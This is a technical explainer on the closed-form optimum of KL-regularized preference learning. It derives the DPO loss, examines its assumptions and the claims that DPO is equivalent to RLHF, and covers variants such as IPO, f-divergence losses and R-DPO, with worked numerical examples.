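# The closed-form optimal policy in preference learning: what rests on it and where its assumptions fail

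## Background: learning from comparisons and the formula for the best policy

Preference learning methods train a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. This usually happens after the model has been trained to predict text from a large corpus and then trained on examples of good answers. A common approach is to fit a numerical reward to the judgments, then look for the model that gets the most reward while staying close to the starting model. If any model is allowed, this problem has an exact solution. The best model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward / constant), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

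Nobody can compute that solution directly for a real language model, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible response. It became important when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to remove a stage from training. Their method, DPO, trains a model on comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Many later methods depend on the same formula.

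### Policies, comparisons and rewards

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to each possible response y. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, usually written π(y|x). Models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but most of the theory treats the whole response as a single choice. Training penalizes the policy for departing from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is typically the model before preference training began.

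The data are comparisons. A labeler sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons over scores because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Even the choices are noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. So a model of the labelers has to deal in probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y):

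P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two responses have equal rewards, labelers are predicted to pick each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, they are predicted to pick the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if the rewards differ by 2, 88% of the time. The predicted choices depend only on this difference, so adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

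Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its two-stage form, first fits a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred and y_l the other one. The second stage freezes the reward model and trains the policy to maximize

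E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and the constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Because text consists of discrete tokens, one cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the model's weights, so this stage normally uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

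Ziegler and colleagues ran this process on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their labelers chose among four responses, which needs a slightly more general loss. They used 5,000 comparisons per task. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

### Why the objective has a KL penalty

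Without the penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate. Expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the highest-reward response, so the policy would give only that response to each prompt, or a few responses if there were a tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration and from a faulty reward, because it would happen even if the learner tried every possible text or the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They note that researchers have seen a milder version in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where the text became less fluent, less varied and more repetitive.

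Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping a full distribution over outputs even in translation and summarization, because it lets one measure how uncertain the model is and because a language model's single most probable output is often poor. They grant that there is a case for wanting only the single best output in these tasks.

The penalty is also useful when the reward is only an estimate. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, often sampled from the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable for very different text. Staying near the reference keeps the policy in the range where the scores are reliable. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also formed part of the task. They asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

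It is less clear how well the KL penalty protects against a flawed reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that explicit KL penalties get more reward from the reward model than stopping training early at the same KL distance, but no more of the true reward it stands in for. If this holds in general, the penalty adds little protection against a bad reward model beyond what early stopping provides. The argument from collapse still holds, as does the algebra below, which works for any reward.

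### Deriving the optimum

Fix a single prompt x. If any policy is allowed, the probabilities chosen for one prompt place no restriction on those for another, so solving the problem for one prompt solves it for all of them. Call the objective J(π) and write out the KL divergence:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now take a factor of −β outside the sum. The reward becomes r/β with a minus sign, and since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the log-ratio:

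J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

This looks very much like a KL divergence between π and the thing in square brackets. The trouble is that the bracketed numbers do not add up to one, so they are not a probability distribution. Their sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the closed-form optimum:

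π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The bracket is therefore Z(x) times π⋆(y|x). Put that back into J and the logarithm splits in two. The piece containing Z(x) is the same for every response, and the probabilities in π add up to one, so it comes out of the sum whole:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and is zero only when π and π⋆ are the same distribution. The maximum is therefore β log Z(x), reached at π = π⋆.

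This argument uses two different KL divergences. The penalty in the original objective measures how far the policy is from the reference, while the divergence in the last line measures how far it is from π⋆, the reference reweighted using the reward. The last line holds for every policy, so any policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π⋆.

A case with three possible responses and β = 1 makes this concrete.

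| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z ≈ 2.79 | 1 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.7. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, so its objective is 0.39, which is worse than not training at all. The closed-form optimum has an average reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32 from the reference, so its objective is 1.03, which matches log 2.79.

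The constant β controls how far the rewards can move the policy from the reference. With β = 0.1 in the same example, C takes more than 99.9% of the probability, so the policy has nearly collapsed. With β = 10, the optimal probabilities are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to those of the reference policy. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that in practice a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one lets it over-optimize.

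Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue for a Bayesian reading of the formula. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy π⋆ is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π⋆ is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. On this reading, the KL penalty needs no separate justification, because it turns reward maximization into approximate inference. They admit that this view offers little help with choosing settings such as β.

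Because the formula multiplies the reference probability, a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however large its reward. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same kind of objective, with a default policy in place of the reference, and imposes this as an explicit condition.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Summing over all the responses a language model can write is much harder than summing over three. The policies of Ziegler and colleagues wrote continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^112 continuations of each prompt. In one test with a known reward, they could still estimate the reward of the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). PPO was still well short of the estimated optimum after two million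 training continuations, the number in their main experiments, though longer training closed most of the gap. For policies far from the reference, even the estimate took too much computation.

Rafailov and colleagues got around the sum by running the formula backwards. Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Every reward is now a statement about how much more, or less, probable the optimal policy makes a response than the reference does. The awkward Z(x) is still there. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other:

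r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π⋆(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π⋆(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but this gap. Substituting it gives the probability of each human choice in terms of two policies, with no reward and no partition function in sight. The last move is to put a trainable policy π_θ (θ stands for the network's weights) where π⋆ was, and to fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over the data:

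L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This loss has the same form as the loss for the reward model, with the reward replaced by β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the implicit reward. Every policy has an implicit reward, which is the reward for which that policy would be the closed-form optimum, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

The three-response example illustrates the inversion. Dividing the optimal probabilities by the reference probabilities gives 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645. The logarithms of these ratios, −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, are the implicit rewards. Each is lower than the original reward (0, 1 or 2) by 1.03, which is log Z. The differences between rewards are unchanged: 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C.

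Training has to find the optimal policy from comparisons, without knowing the rewards. Suppose a very large number of comparisons shows that labelers prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's reward is then 1 higher than A's, and C's is 2 higher. Only one policy fits these gaps and has probabilities that add up to one. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Minimizing the DPO loss finds this policy without computing the partition function Z, which isn't needed for normalization because a language model's probabilities add up to one by construction. Rafailov and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of rewards. Many reward functions differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, and all of them imply the same choices and the same optimal policy. The implicit reward is the one whose partition function equals 1.

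The derivation uses π⋆, the exact optimum for a given reward. The loss replaces it with π_θ, the policy the network currently represents. After training, π_θ is the optimum of the RLHF problem only under further assumptions about the reference policy, the network, the data and the optimizer.

Training itself is simple. At the start π_θ usually equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. The gradient pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the other, with a weight of

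β σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) )

where r̂ is the implicit reward. A pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round gets a weight near β, and a pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets almost none. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Each comparison calls for four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the frozen reference, and the policy never has to write anything while it trains. Lambert fits the loss into four lines of code. The cancellation is not special to pairs either. It goes through in the same way for rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry.

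### Earlier uses of the formula

Rafailov and colleagues call the closed-form optimum straightforward to show and cite four earlier works for it. In those works, a reward determines a target policy, and some training method is then used to approximate that policy. DPO's own contribution is the change of variables that turns a loss on rewards into a loss on policies.

The oldest of the four, *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007), is about controlling robot arms. Its objective has no KL penalty, and its method resembles the closed-form result less closely than readers might expect from the citation. The method first weights each sampled action in proportion to its probability under the current policy times an exponential transformation of its reward. It then refits the policy to the weighted actions and repeats. The weights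 have the same form as the closed-form optimum, with the current policy as the reference, but the normalizing sum includes only actions the robot has tried.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) come much closer in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. They look for the policy that improves most on the one that collected the data, subject to a cap on the KL divergence between the two. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier β gives the same formula, except that the exponent contains the advantage (how much better an action did than the average from that situation) instead of the raw reward. They then fit a neural network to this policy by weighted supervised learning. They had to clip the weights because the exponentials occasionally became large enough to make the gradients explode.

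The penalized objective also came to sequence models through KL control, the study by control theorists, including Todorov and Kappen, of agents that maximize reward while staying near a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, which Rafailov and colleagues cite for the objective, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a recurrent network trained on existing data as the prior and tuned a copy of it to write better melodies and propose more drug-like molecules. Their token-by-token version already has the familiar form, the prior probability of the next token times the exponential of a learned value. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to large pretrained language models, using human comparisons, and wrote down the optimum for whole responses in passing.

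They gave no derivation, as Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) point out in a footnote to their own proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. That proof, essentially the one above, was meant to connect two approaches to fine-tuning, one that maximizes a reward and one that trains a model to match a target distribution specified in advance. With a KL penalty, the first is a case of the second, with π⋆ as the target. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) took that target as given and asked which measure of distance to minimize to reach it. All the measures they consider have the same minimum if the network can represent the target, but their minima can differ if it cannot.

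The argument predates its use in language modelling. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference, the standard technique for approximating a Bayesian posterior by optimization.

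## What the derivation assumes and what it proves

Deriving the DPO loss from a reward takes four steps, each of which relies on a condition that a real training run may not meet.

| Step in the derivation | Condition it relies on |
|---|---|
| The maximum of β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆) is at π = π⋆ | The policy can be any distribution, so π⋆ is available |
| r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z(x) | π_ref gives every response a probability above zero, and β is above zero |
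| P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) | Labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model |
| π_θ takes the place of π⋆ in the loss | Training reaches the exact minimum, on data that determine every reward difference |

### How each condition works

The expression in the table's top row still holds for a network that cannot represent π⋆, but the network cannot attain the expression's maximum. The best policy available is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π⋆), and the closed form doesn't describe that policy. Rafailov and colleagues state their proof for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the probabilities of different responses can vary freely as long as they add up to one. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt and response, so training that raises one probability changes many others.

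Full support matters only when we invert the formula to recover rewards from the optimal policy. If a response has zero reference probability, the ratio π⋆/π_ref is 0/0, and the optimal policy carries no information about that response's reward. Language models usually satisfy this condition strictly, because their output layer gives every token a positive probability. But a response's probability can still be so small that it never appears in the data, and the theorems on coverage address this case.

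Besides making the partition function cancel, the Bradley–Terry model forces comparisons to be consistent. The odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. Suppose a third of labelers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1 to 2. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, and DPO returns the reference policy unchanged. Two-stage RLHF does no better, because it fits the same model to the same data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, though they consider pooling necessary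 at scale and adopt the assumption for most of their analysis.

Suppose the data contain only comparisons between A and B. In the earlier example, an exact fit makes B 1.63 times as probable as A but does not determine C's probability. A policy that gives C 1% of the probability has the same loss as one that gives it 99%, as long as both split the rest between A and B in that ratio. Comparing B with C as well would determine C's probability, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The labels also have to show how often people prefer each response. A single label per pair is not enough for that unless the network generalizes across similar pairs. A later section covers what happens to the loss when all the labels for a pair agree.

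### Theorem 1 of the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues put rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt into one class. Their Theorem 1 is that every such class contains an implicit reward, that is, one of the form

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

for some policy π. In the main text they offer this "under mild assumptions". The appendix spells these out as π_ref(y|x) > 0 for all prompts and responses, and β > 0.

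To prove this, let π be the closed-form optimum for any reward r. By the inverted formula, r − β log Z(x) is the log-ratio above, and it is in the same class as r. The appendix also shows that each class has only one member of this form. If two members had this form, for policies π and π′, they would differ by some f(x), and π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the two members are the same.

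DPO's implicit reward must have a partition function of 1. By Theorem 1, this constraint does not rule out any human preferences. It only fixes the reward's offset for each prompt, which comparisons between responses cannot determine.

The theorem is about which rewards a policy can represent. It takes a known reward and constructs the policy using the closed form, including the partition function, whereas training starts from comparisons and a network. The proof involves no dataset, loss or optimizer and works equally well for a badly wrong reward, so it gives no reason to expect training to find a good one.

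The words "for some policy" also cover every possible distribution. As Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Rafailov and colleagues work with tabular classes, which have a separate adjustable number for every prompt and response. A model that writes one token at a time has a harder job. Shi and colleagues write out the optimal policy for each token:

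π⋆(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token) exp(q/β)

For the last token, q is the reward. For earlier tokens, q is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. The policy's probabilities at every token therefore have to reflect how the reference policy might continue and how much reward those continuations would get, while a reward model only has to score finished text.

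### Three claims called equivalence

People who call DPO equivalent to RLHF can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest claim is that both methods have the same optimum, π⋆, in the ideal case. Shi and colleagues prove this for unlimited data, a reward class that contains the true reward and a policy class that contains π⋆. The derivation in the previous section establishes this claim.

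Within a limited policy class, two-stage RLHF and DPO need not produce the same policy, even with unlimited data. Two-stage RLHF selects the policy with the highest penalized reward, while DPO selects the one whose implicit reward best predicts the labelers' choices. If the class contains π⋆, it is optimal by both criteria, but otherwise the two criteria can select different policies. Shi and colleagues prove that when π⋆ is outside the class, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better, provided that its reward class contains the true reward.

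They also prove that the methods perform equally well when the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios, up to an offset for each prompt. In that case, the fitted reward is the implicit reward of some policy in the policy class. The reinforcement learning stage can reach that policy exactly, and DPO finds the same policy.

The third claim concerns finite data. Swamy and colleagues prove that the methods return the same policy from any dataset, however small, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and both methods optimize exactly. When the objective includes a reference policy, the proof also requires the best-fitting policies to lie in the policy class. The result holds because the maximum likelihood fit doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized.

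Suppose that B beats A in only 6 of 10 comparisons, although 73% of labelers would prefer B. A reward model fitted to these labels estimates the reward gap as log(6/4) ≈ 0.41 instead of 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy for that reward makes B 0.9 times as probable as A, instead of 1.63 times. The two methods are guaranteed to agree, so DPO also gives 0.9 and makes the same error.

Shi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order (k log d)/n. For DPO, no estimator can do better than order d/n once n is large enough. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, k log d is about 69, far smaller than d. The gap arises because the policy has to learn q for the first token, which mixes the reward with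 the reference policy's probabilities, and this mixture isn't sparse. Misspecification isn't the cause, since the reward model and the policy can both represent the truth here.

The two results are compatible because Swamy and colleagues have both methods search the same set of rewards by the same criterion, while Shi and colleagues let the reward model use a shortcut that doesn't help the policy. The term "exact optimization" adds to the confusion because only Shi and colleagues use it to mean unlimited data as well.

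Real training does not seem to meet the conditions under which online and offline training perform equally well. Swamy and colleagues started the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and trained them on the same summarization data, but online training still gave better results than offline training.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, locate the problem in how accurate the learned reward has to be. They remark that the "folklore" of equivalence often relies on the equation

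β log( π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y)

holding for every prompt and every response. They call this unrealistic. Supervised learning can at best make the squared error small on average over responses like those in the data. With a Bradley–Terry loss, even that holds only up to an offset for each prompt.

A learned reward that is accurate on average but not on every response can produce a very different policy, because the formula exponentiates errors. Suppose that all responses to a prompt have the same true reward, that β = 1, and that the learned reward is correct except for one response, where it is 10 too high. If the reference policy produces that response once in 10,000 times, the mean squared error is only 0.01. But exp(10) is about 22,000, so the corresponding policy produces it 69% of the time. A separate reward model with the same error would distort the optimum of two-stage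 RLHF equally. Song and colleagues do derive different coverage requirements for two-stage RLHF and DPO, because in practice people clip or normalize a reward model's output, whereas nothing bounds DPO's log-ratio.

### Does the optimum have to rank responses as people do?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides a further condition. Dividing the closed form for the preferred response by the closed form for the rejected one, and taking logarithms, gives

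log( π⋆(y_w|x) / π⋆(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β

If the reference policy favors the rejected response strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative and the optimal policy favors that response too. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens in the data. When it does, they argue, DPO optimizes for improvement over the reference policy instead of agreement with human preferences, and it can get stuck at a policy that improves on the reference but still favors the rejected response.

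A case with two responses is enough to test this. Let the reference probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1, let the second response have a reward 1 higher than the first, and let β = 1. The closed form gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, and so an optimum of about 0.77 and 0.23. People prefer the second response, but the RLHF optimum still favors the first, which breaks the condition. Now put this optimum into DPO's identity:

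log(0.232/0.1) − log(0.768/0.9) = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1

The logistic function of 1 is 0.73, which is the correct share of labelers who prefer the second response. The identity holds.

The correct policy also minimizes DPO's loss. The table compares this loss for three policies, averaged over labelers who pick the second response 73% of the time and the first 27%.

| Policy | Probabilities | RLHF objective | Average DPO loss |
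|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.693 |
| Closed-form optimum | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.159 | 0.582 |
| Equal split | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.011 | 0.696 |

The closed-form optimum is the best of the three by both measures, and the equal split is the worst. The equal split comes closer to ranking the responses as people do, but its implicit rewards overstate the share of labelers who prefer the second response, putting it at 90%. So the "only if" part of the theorem is false when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

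The error is that Yang and colleagues treat labels inconsistently in the proof. To show that the condition is sufficient, they use Bradley–Terry probabilities. To show that it is necessary, they shift probability from the rejected response to the preferred one and find that the loss falls, but they count only comparisons that the preferred response won. In the example, the other response wins 27% of the time, and the loss on those comparisons rises. At the optimum the two effects balance. Their calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If all labelers did agree, the loss would keep falling as the policy moved toward their choice, whether the reference policy was good or bad.

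Yang and colleagues concede part of this in their appendix. Their main text calls the assumption essential for deriving DPO's preference formula, but in the appendix they grant that the substitution holds whichever response the optimum favors. They write there that RLHF "also produces a policy preferring" the rejected response in this situation. They defend RLHF by arguing that it explicitly makes the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, so one can diagnose the problem and adjust β, whereas DPO's loss curve does not reveal the problem.

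They are right about the loss curve. But DPO has the same β, and adjusting it has the same effect. In the example, the optimum for either method favors the second response once β is below about 0.46. DPO takes from the derivation the identity relating preference probabilities to differences in implicit reward. Neither method guarantees that its optimum will rank responses as people do, because the KL penalty is meant to make the optimum depend partly on the reference policy.

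Such disagreements are common. With β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs in a comparison dataset violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The reward term in their equation averaged 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratio had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the log-ratio determines the result for nearly every pair. It is also a poor measure of quality, because each additional token lowers a response's probability, and a good long answer can easily be less probable than a bad short one. The 45.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the reference policy is misaligned on almost half the pairs.

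Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the objective. It adds γ times the average of log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this becomes the DPO loss with a margin subtracted inside the logistic function:

γ ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

In the two-response example, γ ≈ 0.108 moves the minimum to an equal split, and a larger γ makes the second response more likely than the first. The original objective falls from 0.159 to −0.011, so the new minimum solves a different problem. The margin is also hard to apply as written. For a 100-token response in which each token has probability one half, 1/π_ref is about 10^30, which would far outweigh every other term in the loss. A second version makes the ranking a hard constraint, but Yang and colleagues do not test it.

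In their experiments, CPO had a length-corrected score of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, and DPO had 25.1%. The gap widened when they made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%, with a different model as the judge. These results are a reason to want a stronger push away from a bad reference policy. They are not evidence about whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum, because the KL penalty would also keep the RLHF optimum close to that reference.

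## Training losses derived from the formula

DPO puts the closed-form optimum into a classification loss, but the same substitution works with other rewards, penalties and losses. Most of the methods in this section start from the logarithm of the formula:

β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

A method can change the reward on the right side of the equation, the logarithm on the left, the reference policy, or the loss used to match the two sides.

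### IPO: a win rate as the reward

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) changes the reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a loss that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. They score a response by its win rate, the probability that a labeler prefers it to a response drawn from the distribution μ that produced the data. A win rate always exists, even when preferences are inconsistent. With the usual KL penalty, the optimum is

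π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y beats μ) / β )

Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from another removes the partition function, as in DPO. Write h for the difference between the two log-ratios:

h(y,y′) = log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) )

At the optimum, h(y,y′) equals [P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ)]/β. DPO would substitute this equation into a preference model. IPO instead minimizes the squared difference between the equation's two sides.

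The data contain single labels, not win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore replace the difference in win rates with the label, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For a given pair this is wrong even on average, because the expected label is the chance that y beats y′ and not the difference between their win rates. But if both responses are independent draws from μ, the errors cancel across pairs, and the two losses differ only by a constant. Counting each comparison in both orders then gives

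L_IPO = ( h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β) )²

Some training recipes sample several responses and pair the best with the worst. The proof does not cover such pairs, because they aren't independent draws from one distribution. The proof that the loss has a unique minimum also requires the data to cover every response the reference policy can produce. Without that coverage, comparisons between responses A and B leave the probability of a third response C undetermined in IPO, as they do in DPO.

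In the three-response example from the first section, the win rates of A, B and C against the reference policy are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. With β = 1, the IPO optimum gives them probabilities of 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256, while the DPO optimum gives them 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so IPO never changes the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β). The same β therefore keeps the policy much closer to the reference in IPO than in DPO. The argument that IPO overfits less than DPO, examined in a later section, also relies on this bound.

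Dropping the Bradley–Terry model does not resolve cyclic preferences. In the cycle from the previous section, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, every response wins half of its comparisons, so IPO returns the reference policy, as DPO does.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues present IPO as one member of a family, ΨPO, in which a response's reward is the average of Ψ(p) over alternative responses drawn from μ, where p is the probability that the response is preferred to the alternative. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p. If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average is the ordinary reward minus a constant, which gives the RLHF optimum. Raheja and Pochhi's survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) defines ΨPO differently, as a family in which Ψ acts on the difference between implicit rewards. Its IPO target is also twice as large, so a given β in the survey corresponds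 to half that value in the original.

### Other divergences: f′ in place of the logarithm

The logarithm in the formula comes from the KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, keep the Bradley–Terry model and replace the penalty with β times an f-divergence, the average of f(u) over responses from the reference policy. Here u is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

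r(x,y) = β f′(u) + λ(x) − α(y)

The multiplier λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two of those responses are compared. The multiplier α(y) keeps π(y|x) from going negative. It can differ between responses, so it would not cancel, but it is zero for any response with positive probability.

The method therefore needs an optimum that gives every response some probability. Wang and colleagues ensure this by requiring that π_ref is positive everywhere and that f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. For the divergences they use, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so removing the last of a response's probability always costs more than it gains. The loss is then

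−log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) )

| Divergence | f′(u) | Does the method work? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (the usual penalty) | log u + 1 | Yes; gives DPO |
| Forward KL | −1/u | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1+u)) | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | Yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | No; defined at zero |
| Total variation | 1/2 or −1/2 | No; not invertible |

With the chi-squared divergence and β = 0.25, the best policy in the three-response example gives A zero probability, B 0.36 and C 0.64. The difference in β f′(u) between B and A is then 0.6, which is less than the true reward gap of 1 by α(A) = 0.4. No policy can reproduce all the gaps here, because A would need a negative probability. A later section covers χPO, which combines this divergence with KL.

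Wang and colleagues first write the optimum as π_ref times the inverse of f′ at r/β, divided by a normalizing constant. This formula is correct for reverse KL but not in general. With forward KL and positive rewards, it would make the responses with the lowest rewards more probable. Their theorem is unaffected because it uses λ, which enters inside the inverse function.

In experiments on a dialogue dataset with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, reverse KL had an alignment accuracy of 67.2%, Jensen–Shannon 66.8% and forward KL 54.3%, but forward KL produced the most varied text. The same β can give a stronger penalty under one divergence than another, so part of the difference may come from penalty strength rather than the choice of divergence. Forward KL's f′ is −1 when the policy equals the reference and never rises above 0, so raising the preferred response's probability from its reference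 value can add at most β to the margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 has to come almost entirely from making the other response less probable.

### Adding a known term to the reward

Developers may want something that the labelers did not judge, or may want to correct a bias in the labels. Suppose the goal is to maximize r + m, where m is a known function of the prompt and response. The optimum is proportional to π_ref exp((r + m)/β), and solving for r gives

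r(x,y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − m(x,y) + β log Z(x)

The labelers' choices still depend on r alone, so the loss becomes

−log σ( β h(y_w,y_l) − [ m(x,y_w) − m(x,y_l) ] )

R-DPO uses this to discourage long answers, with m equal to −α times the number of tokens. If α = 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 1 to the margin. If labelers prefer that response 73% of the time, the length term accounts for the whole preference, and the loss is lowest when the policy keeps π_ref's odds between the two responses. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* treats R-DPO as ordinary DPO with a different base policy, π_ref multiplied by exp(−α|y|/β), where |y| is the length. This base policy favors short answers before training begins. Any known term can move into the reference policy in this way.

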